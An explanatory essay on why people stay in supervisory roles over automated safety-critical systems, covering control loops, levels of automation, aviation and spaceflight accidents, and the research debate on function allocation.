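# Why people remain in automated decision loops in safety-critical systems

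## How a person supervises an automatic system

In aircraft, power stations and hospitals, automatic equipment does much of the continuous work of keeping speeds, pressures and doses where they should be. People still decide what the equipment should do, watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. It matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment.

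### The control loop

Equipment of this kind depends on the control loop, in which a controller repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Peet's *Lecture 1*, from a control course at Arizona State University, uses the common classroom example of home heating. The householder chooses a temperature as the set point, the target value that someone gives a controller to hold. A thermometer measures the temperature of the room, and subtracting that reading from the set point gives the error. When the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve to drive the error to zero.

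The loop is "closed" because its parts form a complete cycle, from sensor to controller to heater to room and back to the sensor. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on a control textbook's companion website, explains that the loop is "open" when something breaks that cycle. A heater on a simple timer runs open-loop, burning gas for an hour whether the room is cold or hot.

Between the sensor and the valve sits what engineers call a control law, which University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* defines as the rule for mapping sensor signals to the signals that drive the equipment. One of the commonest is the PID controller:

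u = k₁e + k₂∫e dt + k₃(de/dt), where e = r − y

Here y is the measured value, r the set point, e the error and u the command to the valve or motor. The first term corrects in proportion to the present error, but on its own it does not bring the error to zero. The second adds up past error and removes what remains. The third depends on how fast the error is changing, so it corrects for where the error is heading. A designer chooses the three constants beforehand. The set point comes from outside the formula.

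An autopilot holding altitude works on the same principle. According to *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook for pilots, the pilot presses the altitude button when the aircraft reaches the desired height. The autopilot then keeps the aircraft at the air pressure measured at that moment, which indicates altitude because pressure falls with height. It will maintain the altitude "until fuel starvation", according to a caption in the chapter. The autopilot computes how far the nose must pitch up or down, and electric devices called servos move the control surfaces. Most autopilots also adjust the trim, a setting that keeps the aircraft steady without constant force on the controls.

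That caption describes rule-based automation rather well. A rule-based machine acts on conditions and responses its designers wrote down in advance. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, contrasts such machines with machine learning and points out that, given stable inputs, they do exactly what their programmers specified. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" from the legal notion of an "AI system".

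An autopilot can endanger an aircraft by following the pilot's settings exactly. Many autopilots can hold a rate of climb as well as an altitude. According to the FAA chapter, if the pilot enters a higher rate than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The control loop has then worked as designed, and the error is in the rate the pilot entered.

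### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in two senses. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The looser sense also covers a computer that turns commands into detailed actions without any immediate feedback. The person at the console may not be able to tell which is happening, because both look the same from there.

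The term "supervisor" comes from an analogy with an office manager, who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable they are, the less the manager needs to be involved. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. In a more complex case, one person may work through a single computer that directs many separate control loops. In both cases, the supervisor acts occasionally, whereas a manual controller acted continuously, and the work depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination.

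Sheridan and Hennessy describe that work as a cycle of five steps, which an ordinary flight can illustrate:

1. Plan. The supervisor sets subgoals that serve the overall task and decides what to hand to the computer. A pilot bound for a distant airport settles on a cruising altitude of 9,000 feet.
2. Instruct. The supervisor programs the plan into the computer. The pilot enters the altitude and engages the autopilot.
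3. Monitor. The supervisor watches the automatic operation and makes small corrections to the set points. The pilot checks that the right mode is active and that the aircraft really is levelling off at 9,000 feet.
4. Intervene. The supervisor breaks into the loop to stop a task, start another or deal with a fault. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand.
5. Learn. The supervisor draws on the experience to plan better next time.

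For the fourth step, the FAA chapter tells pilots either to leave the autopilot alone or to disengage it, and never to "help" it. If a pilot pushes on the controls while altitude hold is engaged, the automatic trim works against the push. The FAA warns that in more than a few cases, pilots who tried to help this way lost control completely and crashed.

The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form an inner loop with little or no delay, as when a pilot sees a small deviation and turns a knob. Intervening leads back to instructing after an intermediate delay, as when a pilot takes over, fixes a minor fault and then reprograms the autopilot. Learning leads back to planning only after a long delay. This outer loop covers major faults, start-ups and shutdowns, and it might run from one flight to the next or through an airline's revision of its procedures.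 Sheridan and Hennessy rank the delays but don't put clock times on them. An error in the plan can therefore persist through many quick and competent corrections in the inner loop.

Automatic systems handle some emergencies as well as routine work. In the nuclear plants of 1984, electronic triggers already started the main safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection, when conditions became extreme. Operators took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures entirely by themselves. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the supervisor handles rare, unusual or unforeseen events. Designers therefore have to provide information and controls without knowing which events will occur.

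The workshop concluded that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed", because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. In the altitude loop, the sensor, autopilot and control surfaces form a closed cycle, but the target of 9,000 feet comes from outside it. An engineer can add a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and automatically supplies the next target when the aircraft reaches each point. But a person programmed that route, so the system still depends on human input, now one level higher.

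The nine experts reached this conclusion about structure through discussion, without an experiment. It is also partly true by definition, because if a machine set every subgoal, nobody would be supervising as the report defines the word. The conclusion therefore shows where a person enters such a system, but it does not prove that a machine could never do the person's job there.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

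The cycle describes what a supervisor does but little of the thinking involved. The usual vocabulary for that thinking comes from Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, one of the nine at Sarasota. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he observes that highly automated plants still depend on staff to cope with "badly structured and probably unforeseen" situations, then distinguishes three levels of human performance. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives a cockpit example of each.

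Skill-based performance is smooth, practised action that runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to scan the instruments, spot at once any gap between the aircraft's actual and intended state, and correct it. Cummings notes that engineers learn the same process in basic control theory, where the gap is called the error signal. Altitude hold takes over this part of flying.

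In rule-based performance a person follows a stored rule or procedure, acquired from experience, from instruction or from something like a cookbook recipe. When an engine warning light comes on, pilots recognise that they should consult the manual, find the right procedure and work through it. The finding can be harder than the following, because a single audible alert may indicate several different failures. (Rasmussen's phrase describes human conduct and should not be confused with rule-based automation, though the resemblance is real: both apply a response that somebody worked out earlier.)

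Knowledge-based performance is needed when no known rule fits the situation. The person has to state the goal explicitly, form possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or by thinking them through with a mental model of how the system works. Cummings's example is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost thrust in both engines after striking birds near New York in 2009. The captain had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or land in the Hudson River, and he chose the river based on a quick mental simulation.

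Rasmussen says that the line between skill and rule is not sharp and depends on training and attention. As a rough test, people can usually report the rules they follow but cannot explain how they exercise a skill. Moving up to the knowledge level is hard, which he illustrates with testimony to Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator had taken a high reading on a level gauge to mean too much water in the system, because he interpreted it through an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew searching for the right procedure. Nobody had written one, so the crew needed to reason about the plant instead of looking for a rule.

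### In, on and out of the loop

A separate vocabulary describes how much control the person has over each action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) applies the now familiar three-way version to weapons. With a person in the loop, the machine acts only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the machine acts while someone oversees it and can override it. With the person out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

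One weapon can fit two of these descriptions. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) use the example of Patriot, a US air defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it. The most useful question to ask of any such system is what happens when the person does nothing. In civil aviation, the EUROCONTROL paper describes a prototype assistant for airport control towers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, which puts the controller on the loop.

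One weakness of the labels is that they depend on how the process is defined. DiNapoli shows this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver doing the same things is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and off and steering the car, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and distance. The labels also do not measure how good the oversight is. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon under nominal supervision as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Watching a reliable machine for long periods is also hard. There are finer scales of automation, the best known of which has ten levels.

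The FAA now avoids the problem by classifying tasks instead of aircraft. In the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over. Autonomous automation needs no monitoring and gives the pilot no way to do the task. The fourth category, alternative automation, doesn't exactly match any of the three labels. It needs no supervision while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task when it cannot. A single aircraft may have tasks in several categories.

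### Five roles that people keep

Within the supervisory cycle, people in safety-critical work keep five roles.

| Role | Steps of the cycle | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aims | Plan, instruct | Choosing 9,000 feet and entering it |
| Checking the alarms | Monitor | Judging whether a warning of a trim fault is true |
| Handling the unforeseen | Intervene, learn | Flying on after a failure that no checklist covers |
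| Weighing conflicting aims | Plan, intervene | Trading a punctual arrival against a safer route |
| Answering for the result | All five | Accounting for the decisions made on the flight |

The match is inexact in places. Checking an alarm falls between monitoring and intervening, and Sheridan, in the short essay *Automation*, makes diagnosing problems a separate step, for a total of six. Conflicts between aims can arise at any point. Sheridan and Hennessy mention landing on time versus landing safely, and keeping a plant running versus taking the cautious action. An operator may face either conflict while planning or during a fault.

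Responsibility for the result is separate from the steps of supervision and falls on whoever planned, instructed, watched or failed to intervene. Some of those people may be designers who finished their work years earlier. Sheridan and Hennessy left it as an open design question whether the operator, the computer or the designers of the decision system are responsible for how the system performs. The FAA divides responsibility between the manufacturer, which must build systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot, who must conduct the particular flight safely with the systems and conditions at hand.

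## Why rules written in advance run out

The usual case for keeping people in these roles starts from a weakness of rule-based automation: its designers cannot write a rule for everything. That weakness alone does not show that a person would help. The full argument has five premises:

1. Rule-based automation responds only to the variables and cases that its designers specified.
2. Some decisions in safety-critical work cannot be fully specified beforehand.
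3. A person on the spot can supply what the designers left out.
4. That person has the time and the information to do so.
5. The gain exceeds the harm from the person's own errors.

If all five premises hold, a system is safer with a person in it than without one. The argument fails if any premise is false, so designers have to check it separately for each task. It may justify keeping a pilot to diagnose engine faults but not to hold altitude by hand.

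### What a rule leaves out

Rules written in advance can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. Its ground spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft to brake, would extend only if both main landing gears carried enough weight or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The designers had chosen these conditions to define when the aircraft was on the ground. The right gear touched the runway nine seconds before the left, and neither condition was met until the left gear came down. The crew could not override the rule. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. The rule was not the only cause, as the crew had also kept extra speed in case of sudden wind changes and touched down far along the runway.

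Cummings describes the same limit in software that searches for the best solution to a problem. Such software can use only the measurable variables that its designers judged critical at the start. A route planner will usually find the quickest path between two points, but an accident or a storm missing from its data can make that path slow or impassable.

If some decisions cannot be fully specified, more careful designers would also fail to write complete rules for them. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that formal control theory would require equations linking a process's inputs and expected disturbances to its outputs, and a numerical measure of good performance that also counts time, energy and other costs. Sheridan and Hennessy think this is impossible in practice because engineers never fully understand the real process, and each person usually has a different, imprecise measure of good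 performance.

### Counting the cases

Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each of which either works or has failed. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 possible pairs of failed parts, and a team could plausibly write a response for each pair. But the parts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combined states. Writing a response for every state, at ten minutes each, would take one engineer almost a century of full-time work, and adding one more part would double that time.

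A designer can't list this many cases one by one, but a good rule doesn't require it. The PID formula covers every size of error in a single line. Most of the million states are also very unlikely. If each part is out of order a thousandth of the time, independently of the rest, three or more will be out of order at once only about a millionth of the time.

Software testers can also avoid trying every state of the whole machine by testing every combination of up to six factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on studies of software failures from 1999 to 2004. Most failures depended on one or two factors, and nearly all on six or fewer. A two-factor failure might appear only when the altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. Testing combinations takes far fewer tests because each test of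 the 20-part machine sets all the parts at once, and so checks one combination in each of the 38,760 possible groups of six. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it does not guarantee finding every defect. It also covers only the factors that somebody thought to list.

### The qualification problem

Nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to work, even a simple one. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980), a paper on how computers might reason with common sense. His example is a rule for crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, makes the general claim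 that it is difficult or impossible to specify in advance every condition that should hold before an action.

People step into a boat without working through such a list. They assume the boat is usable unless they have noticed something wrong. McCarthy formalized this habit as a rule of conjecture he named circumscription. It lets a program conclude that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has been given. In a toy world of blocks, the main rule is that moving one block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it. A separate list gives the possible obstacles, such as another block on top or too much weight, and a programmer can extend it without changing the main rule. New facts can also overturn old conclusions, which ordinary logic does not allow. If someone adds that the boat has a leak, the program can no longer conclude that it is usable.

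McCarthy himself acknowledges that the method's conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention guarantees that the boat in a puzzle has no hidden leak, but at a real river that is only a hypothesis.

McCarthy thought that people and programs both have to jump to conclusions in this way, so the qualification problem alone does not distinguish them. Any advantage a person has is more practical. For example, someone sitting in the boat can notice water around their feet even if nobody installed a sensor for it.

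### Uncertainty and sensors

Cummings's advice to designers depends on that practical difference. She adds expertise above Rasmussen's levels of skill, rule and knowledge, and plots all four against uncertainty. She calls a situation uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. The uncertainty may come from the surroundings, as with birds near an airport, from failing sensors, or from the variable behaviour of people and some algorithms. As it rises, she shifts work from computers to people.

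Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, as long as uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Autopilots meet both conditions, as do the driverless trucks that shuttle between fixed points in mines. The trucks repeated their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road until engineers programmed in some variation. In 2014, surgical robots still lacked sensors reliable enough to close the control loop, so a surgeon guided the instruments remotely.

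Cummings recommends automating rule-based tasks only where engineers have established and tested the rules well, as in much of a nuclear plant. For knowledge-based tasks, she recommends that computers organise and filter data for a person, and she judges human reasoning superior where the work takes expertise. The chart has no units, and she offers it as a way to frame questions about a design. Her scheme implies that engineers can sometimes automate more without a cleverer machine, by fitting better sensors or making the surroundings more predictable.

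### What the person has to bring

Even where designers have left something out, a person helps only by noticing it and acting in time. Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 that experts generally believed human supervisors were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances. Cummings cites an experiment in which one operator controlled several robots in a search task. In the best case, results were 50% better when the operator coached the automation than when it was left alone.

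The premises about time and error are weaker. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that a situation may require more speed, knowledge or precision than the operator has. They think decision errors are most likely when the person is the last resort, which is also when the argument depends most on the person's success. Operators can also intervene too often and make a process unstable. In the Air France 447 crash of 2009, ice led to false instrument readings, and Cummings judges that the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge remarked that operators are left with the tasks designers could not automate, and there is no guarantee that people do those tasks well.

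### More rules, duplicate equipment and safe stops

An engineer who wants a system to run without a person can write more rules, duplicate the equipment, or make the system stop safely when no rule fits. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows the limits of all three approaches.

About 37 seconds into the flight, both units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement shut down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown to a value related to horizontal velocity that was too large for the software to store as a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket that picked up horizontal speed much more slowly.

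The engineers found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the accident, because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin made them safe, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Protecting that variable too would probably have saved the rocket, and a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the specification. The accident is good evidence that designers overlook cases, but because this case could have been specified, it is weak evidence that some cases can't be.

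Sometimes a rule added to solve one problem only creates another. Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), imagines a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but stopping may cause another problem later.

Duplicate equipment works well against random faults. If two units fail independently, each on one flight in a thousand, both fail on one flight in a million. Ariane's two units ran identical software, so both failed on the same number. The backup failed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) before the primary. Separately written software might have avoided this, but two teams working from the same incomplete specification could still have made the same mistake.

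A safe stop is the most attractive remedy because it needs no list of cases. A lift can halt with its brakes on while the passengers wait for a technician. A nuclear reactor can shut itself down, although people must then take follow-up action. On Ariane, however, the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board identified that shutdown as the fatal decision. A unit that restarted in flight could not recalculate the rocket's attitude. The rocket began to break up about two seconds after the shutdown, which left no time for a person to help.

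An aircraft in flight cannot stop where it is, so the nearest equivalent is an automatic landing. In December 2025 a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin Autoland, in its first real emergency, landed the aircraft near Denver with no injuries. The operator's chief executive said that Autoland had switched itself on, according to FLYING Magazine. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The landing strengthens the safe-stop objection, at least for a small aircraft that, unlike Flight 1549, has working engines and a runway within reach.

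### "Cannot yet", "cannot" and "should not"

People who argue for keeping a human in the loop often conflate three claims: that machines cannot yet do a task, that they cannot do it in principle, and that they should not do it.

Cummings concluded that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were beyond computers "for now", partly because computer vision was weak in 2014. Learned systems have improved a great deal since then, so anyone who relies on her conclusion has to check it against current machines.

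The claim that machines cannot in principle replace people needs a much stronger argument than the incompleteness of written rules. Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he rejected the inference that people are therefore not machines. Even if anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine, it doesn't follow that people, who have no such set, are not machines. By the same reasoning, since all dogs are animals and a cat is not a dog, a cat would not be an animal. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which govern a body whether or not anyone has written them down. He had written a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from watching it. So a machine can follow laws that its observers cannot work out.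 The impossibility of listing every case limits rule-based automation, but it leaves open what a machine trained on data could do.

The claim that a machine should not make a decision is moral or political, and measuring the machine's performance cannot settle it. A hospital might find that a machine allocates the last intensive-care bed as well as doctors do and still insist that a doctor decide. Someone who objects on moral or political grounds but argues only that the machine is unreliable will lose the argument once the machine improves.

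### Why responsibility needs its own argument

The five premises concern who does a task better. They can support keeping people to set aims, check alarms, handle the unforeseen and weigh conflicting aims. But if a machine did all of that perfectly, the premises would give no reason to keep a person. Anyone the system harmed could still ask who must explain the decision, pay compensation or take the blame. The answer depends on who had authority and what the law can demand of them, and little on their skill at reading instruments.

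The need for someone to answer for an outcome justifies keeping a person in the loop only if answering for it requires some control while the system is running. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that project partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect. Those partners could answer for the rocket even though it flew with nobody on board.

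## Levels of automation and how work is divided

Keeping a person in the loop is justified for some tasks but not others, so designers have to decide which tasks go to people and which to machines. Engineers call this function allocation. Researchers have offered lists and scales to guide it since 1951, and aviation regulators now use such scales to plan their rules for AI. The scales' usefulness to designers is still disputed.

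### Fitts's list

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council compared people with machines to prepare for a national air traffic control system. The comparison is named after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Engineers also call it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

In Cummings's version, machines are faster, stronger and more consistent than people. They can take in many streams of information at once, while a person mostly handles one. Machines store facts exactly, but people are better at remembering principles and strategies. Machines reason by deduction, quickly and accurately, but are bad at correcting errors. People reason by induction and more slowly, but they correct errors well and cope better with variation and noise in what they perceive.

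A list like this describes the machines of its day. It describes machines as poor at recognising patterns, which learned systems now do well in many fields. It also gives the designer no quantities. An engineer deciding whether an operator or a sensor should detect leaks in a new plant needs to know how often operators would miss a leak on that plant's displays, and nobody can measure that before the plant exists. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that Fitts and his colleagues already saw the need for data on human performance. In 1985 Harold Price concluded that the data did not exist and probably never would.

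The list also assigns each task wholly to one side, although people and machines often share a task, as when a computer proposes a route and a pilot accepts it. Cummings writes that many control engineers regard the person as a mere disturbance that good design should remove, and a list of things that machines do better can seem to justify removing the person.

### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles with mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were nearing the greatest depth at which they could work safely, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such varied underwater jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore looked at ways for people and machines to share the work, and set out ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a decision.

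Their original table was three pages long, with arrows linking the person's actions to the computer's. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains that later authors usually print a condensed list instead. The table below gives the ten levels in that list, and its right-hand column shows what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
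|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | The computer acts |
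| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode is therefore level 5, and its automatic mode is level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

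A computer can have more power at a lower level of automation than at a higher one. Johnson and colleagues raise the case of a low-level computer that filters the options when the person has no other way of finding them. A navigation computer at level 3 could leave the only safe airport off its shortlist. The pilot would then have less influence over the outcome than with a level 6 computer that announced a bad choice in time for a veto.

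The title of the 1978 table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but many later researchers assigned levels to whole systems in which people and machines make many decisions at once. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

### Four stages

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a designer can describe a system by four levels instead of one.

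Some hospital pumps let patients give themselves pain relief after surgery. The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump delivers a dose of an opioid such as morphine. Too much of the drug can slow or stop the patient's breathing.

The first stage is measuring the patient's breathing. A nurse can count breaths every hour, or sensors can measure them continuously. The second stage is working out what the measurements mean. The nurse may judge from experience that the patient is too drowsy, or software may combine breathing rate and blood oxygen into an estimate of the danger. The third stage is deciding whether to give a dose and how large, which the patient, a nurse or the software could do. The fourth stage is giving the drug, which a nurse can inject by hand or a motor can deliver.

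On an ordinary pump, people do most of the measuring, judging and deciding, and the machine delivers the dose. The one exception is that after each dose the pump refuses further requests, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, to prevent an overdose (Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). For that decision the pump is at level 10, because it gives nothing however often the patient squeezes.

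The four levels can vary separately, within limits. A hospital could add breathing sensors and warning software while still leaving every dose to the patient. But letting software choose the dose would make sense only if the software received the measurements it needed.

### What happens as automation increases

Single experiments had given mixed answers about how more automation affects performance, so Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it worked at a higher level, at a later stage, or both. This rule cannot rank two systems if each is more automated than the other at a different stage, such as a pain pump with sophisticated analysis and manual dosing and one with crude analysis and automatic dosing. None of the 18 experiments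 compared such a pair.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. In its simplest form,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance rises with automation in two of them and falls in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Tau ranges from −1, when performance falls in every pair, to 1, when it rises in every pair.

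While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (overall tau = 0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34). More automation also improved performance on a second, simultaneous task (0.29), but it reduced people's awareness of the situation (−0.29). Their reported workload fell too (−0.24), though not by a statistically significant amount. Onnasch and colleagues call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and helped select the action.

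These figures measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far they moved, so a tau of 0.51 does not mean that performance improved by half. A designer also needs to know the size of the effects. Suppose automation saves $1 on every flight where it works and loses $1,000 on every flight where it fails. It breaks even if it fails about once in 1,000 flights. The meta-analysis supports the existence of both the saving and the loss, but a designer would have to find the amounts elsewhere.

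### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds in real workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those had military personnel do a task outside their expertise. They compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked with four levels of automated procedures in a full-scale simulator.

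More automation improved routine performance for the airline pilots (a tau of 1), worsened it for the military personnel routing drones (−0.82), and made no significant difference in the other three studies. The average tau for the five studies is 0.04, compared with 0.51 for the original 18. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

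This is strong evidence against the claim about routine performance, but little evidence against the claim about failure. Only one of the five studies measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no significant difference. The method also treats any statistically nonsignificant difference as zero, although experiments with few participants often miss real effects. The professionals' results therefore don't show whether the lumberjack effect is absent from real control rooms or just hard to detect there.

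Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who ran several of the original experiments. By their account, Kaber accepts that individual experiments conflict and that researchers should study more realistic work. But he thinks that models of levels are convenient, that designers have nothing better, and that finer distinctions would improve the predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory that predicts badly. They suspect the concepts themselves are faulty, in which case more detail would not help. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is closer to Kaber's view, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of the concerns about its use in design.

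Industry experience also gives the critics some support. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report on flight-deck automation, which found that several airlines first taught pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels. The airlines dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural order. They now let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

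Designers can still use levels of automation to describe who does what. They can also treat the lumberjack effect as a warning and test how operators cope when the automation fails. But the evidence does not justify predicting a crew's performance in a new cockpit from the level of automation chosen for it.

### Why dividing the work changes it

Lists and levels can also encourage the belief that a designer can give one task to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Critics call this the substitution myth, and Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued against it in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* If a hospital automates the dosing of pain relief, its nurses have fewer injections to give, but they also have to set the pump, check that the sensors are still attached and respond to the alarms.

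Johnson and colleagues argue that levels focus designers on how independent a machine is, when they need to know how the person and the machine depend on each other. In their example, which is close to level 6, the person depends on the computer for options, the reasons behind its choice and some indication of how confident it is, while the computer depends on the person for preferences, limits and approval. The two can also help each other in ways that the task does not strictly require, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues want designers to write down these dependencies for each step, which can expose gaps. For example, the description of level 6 includes enough time for the person to stop the computer, but the accompanying list of functions contains no way to stop it.

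The landing of Flight 1549 on the Hudson shows how closely human and automated work can be linked. Cummings points out that after a complete engine failure, the flight control system of an Airbus A320 trims the aircraft, computes the best gliding speed and adjusts the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain. She considers this support critical to the outcome. A list that assigned flying to the machine and deciding to the captain would be accurate, but it would omit how much his decision depended on a steady glide.

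Defenders of levels can accept these criticisms. Cummings grants that levels are imperfect and that nobody intended them as rigid criteria. She values them because they help engineers with no training in human factors picture the possible designs, and give them a language for debating competing ones. Sheridan and Verplank themselves expected that better computers would increase the need for good communication between person and machine. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about levels, but warn against replacing them with another single idea, such as teamwork or trust.

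### High automation with high human control

The ten-level scale has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman rejects that trade-off. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and uses a pain pump to illustrate the four combinations of high and low.

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Much human control | The patient squeezes a trigger, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software sets a safe dose from sensor readings and medical data |
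| Little human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine sets the dose from the time of day, activity and sensor readings |

For complex and poorly understood tasks, he recommends combining high human control with high automation. His version of the pain-relief pump would explain to patients why it limits the drug, and staff in a hospital control centre would monitor hundreds of pumps at once. A fully automatic pump's sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, and more computing power would not change that.

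Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before anyone could intervene. He warns against both too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, he writes, the designers of an automatic flight control function relied on a single sensor and believed the function could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control allows deadly mistakes, which designers can prevent with interlocks. One interlock he describes keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing gear gauge indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. This protection is sensible, but the same kind of condition kept the spoilers retracted on the Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw.

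His framework is a design argument without an experiment to support it, and he acknowledges that nobody yet has objective measures of control and autonomy. The patient with the advanced pump may also have less control than the patient with the simple one. Both can ask for relief, but the patient with the advanced pump gives up some control over how it is provided, because software decides the dose.

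This suggests that the ten-level scale holds for single decisions and Shneiderman's view holds for whole systems. For a single decision, such as the size of the next dose, either the person or the machine has final authority, and giving it to one takes it from the other. But a whole system involves many decisions, so a designer can automate most of them and still give people firm control over the few that matter most to them.

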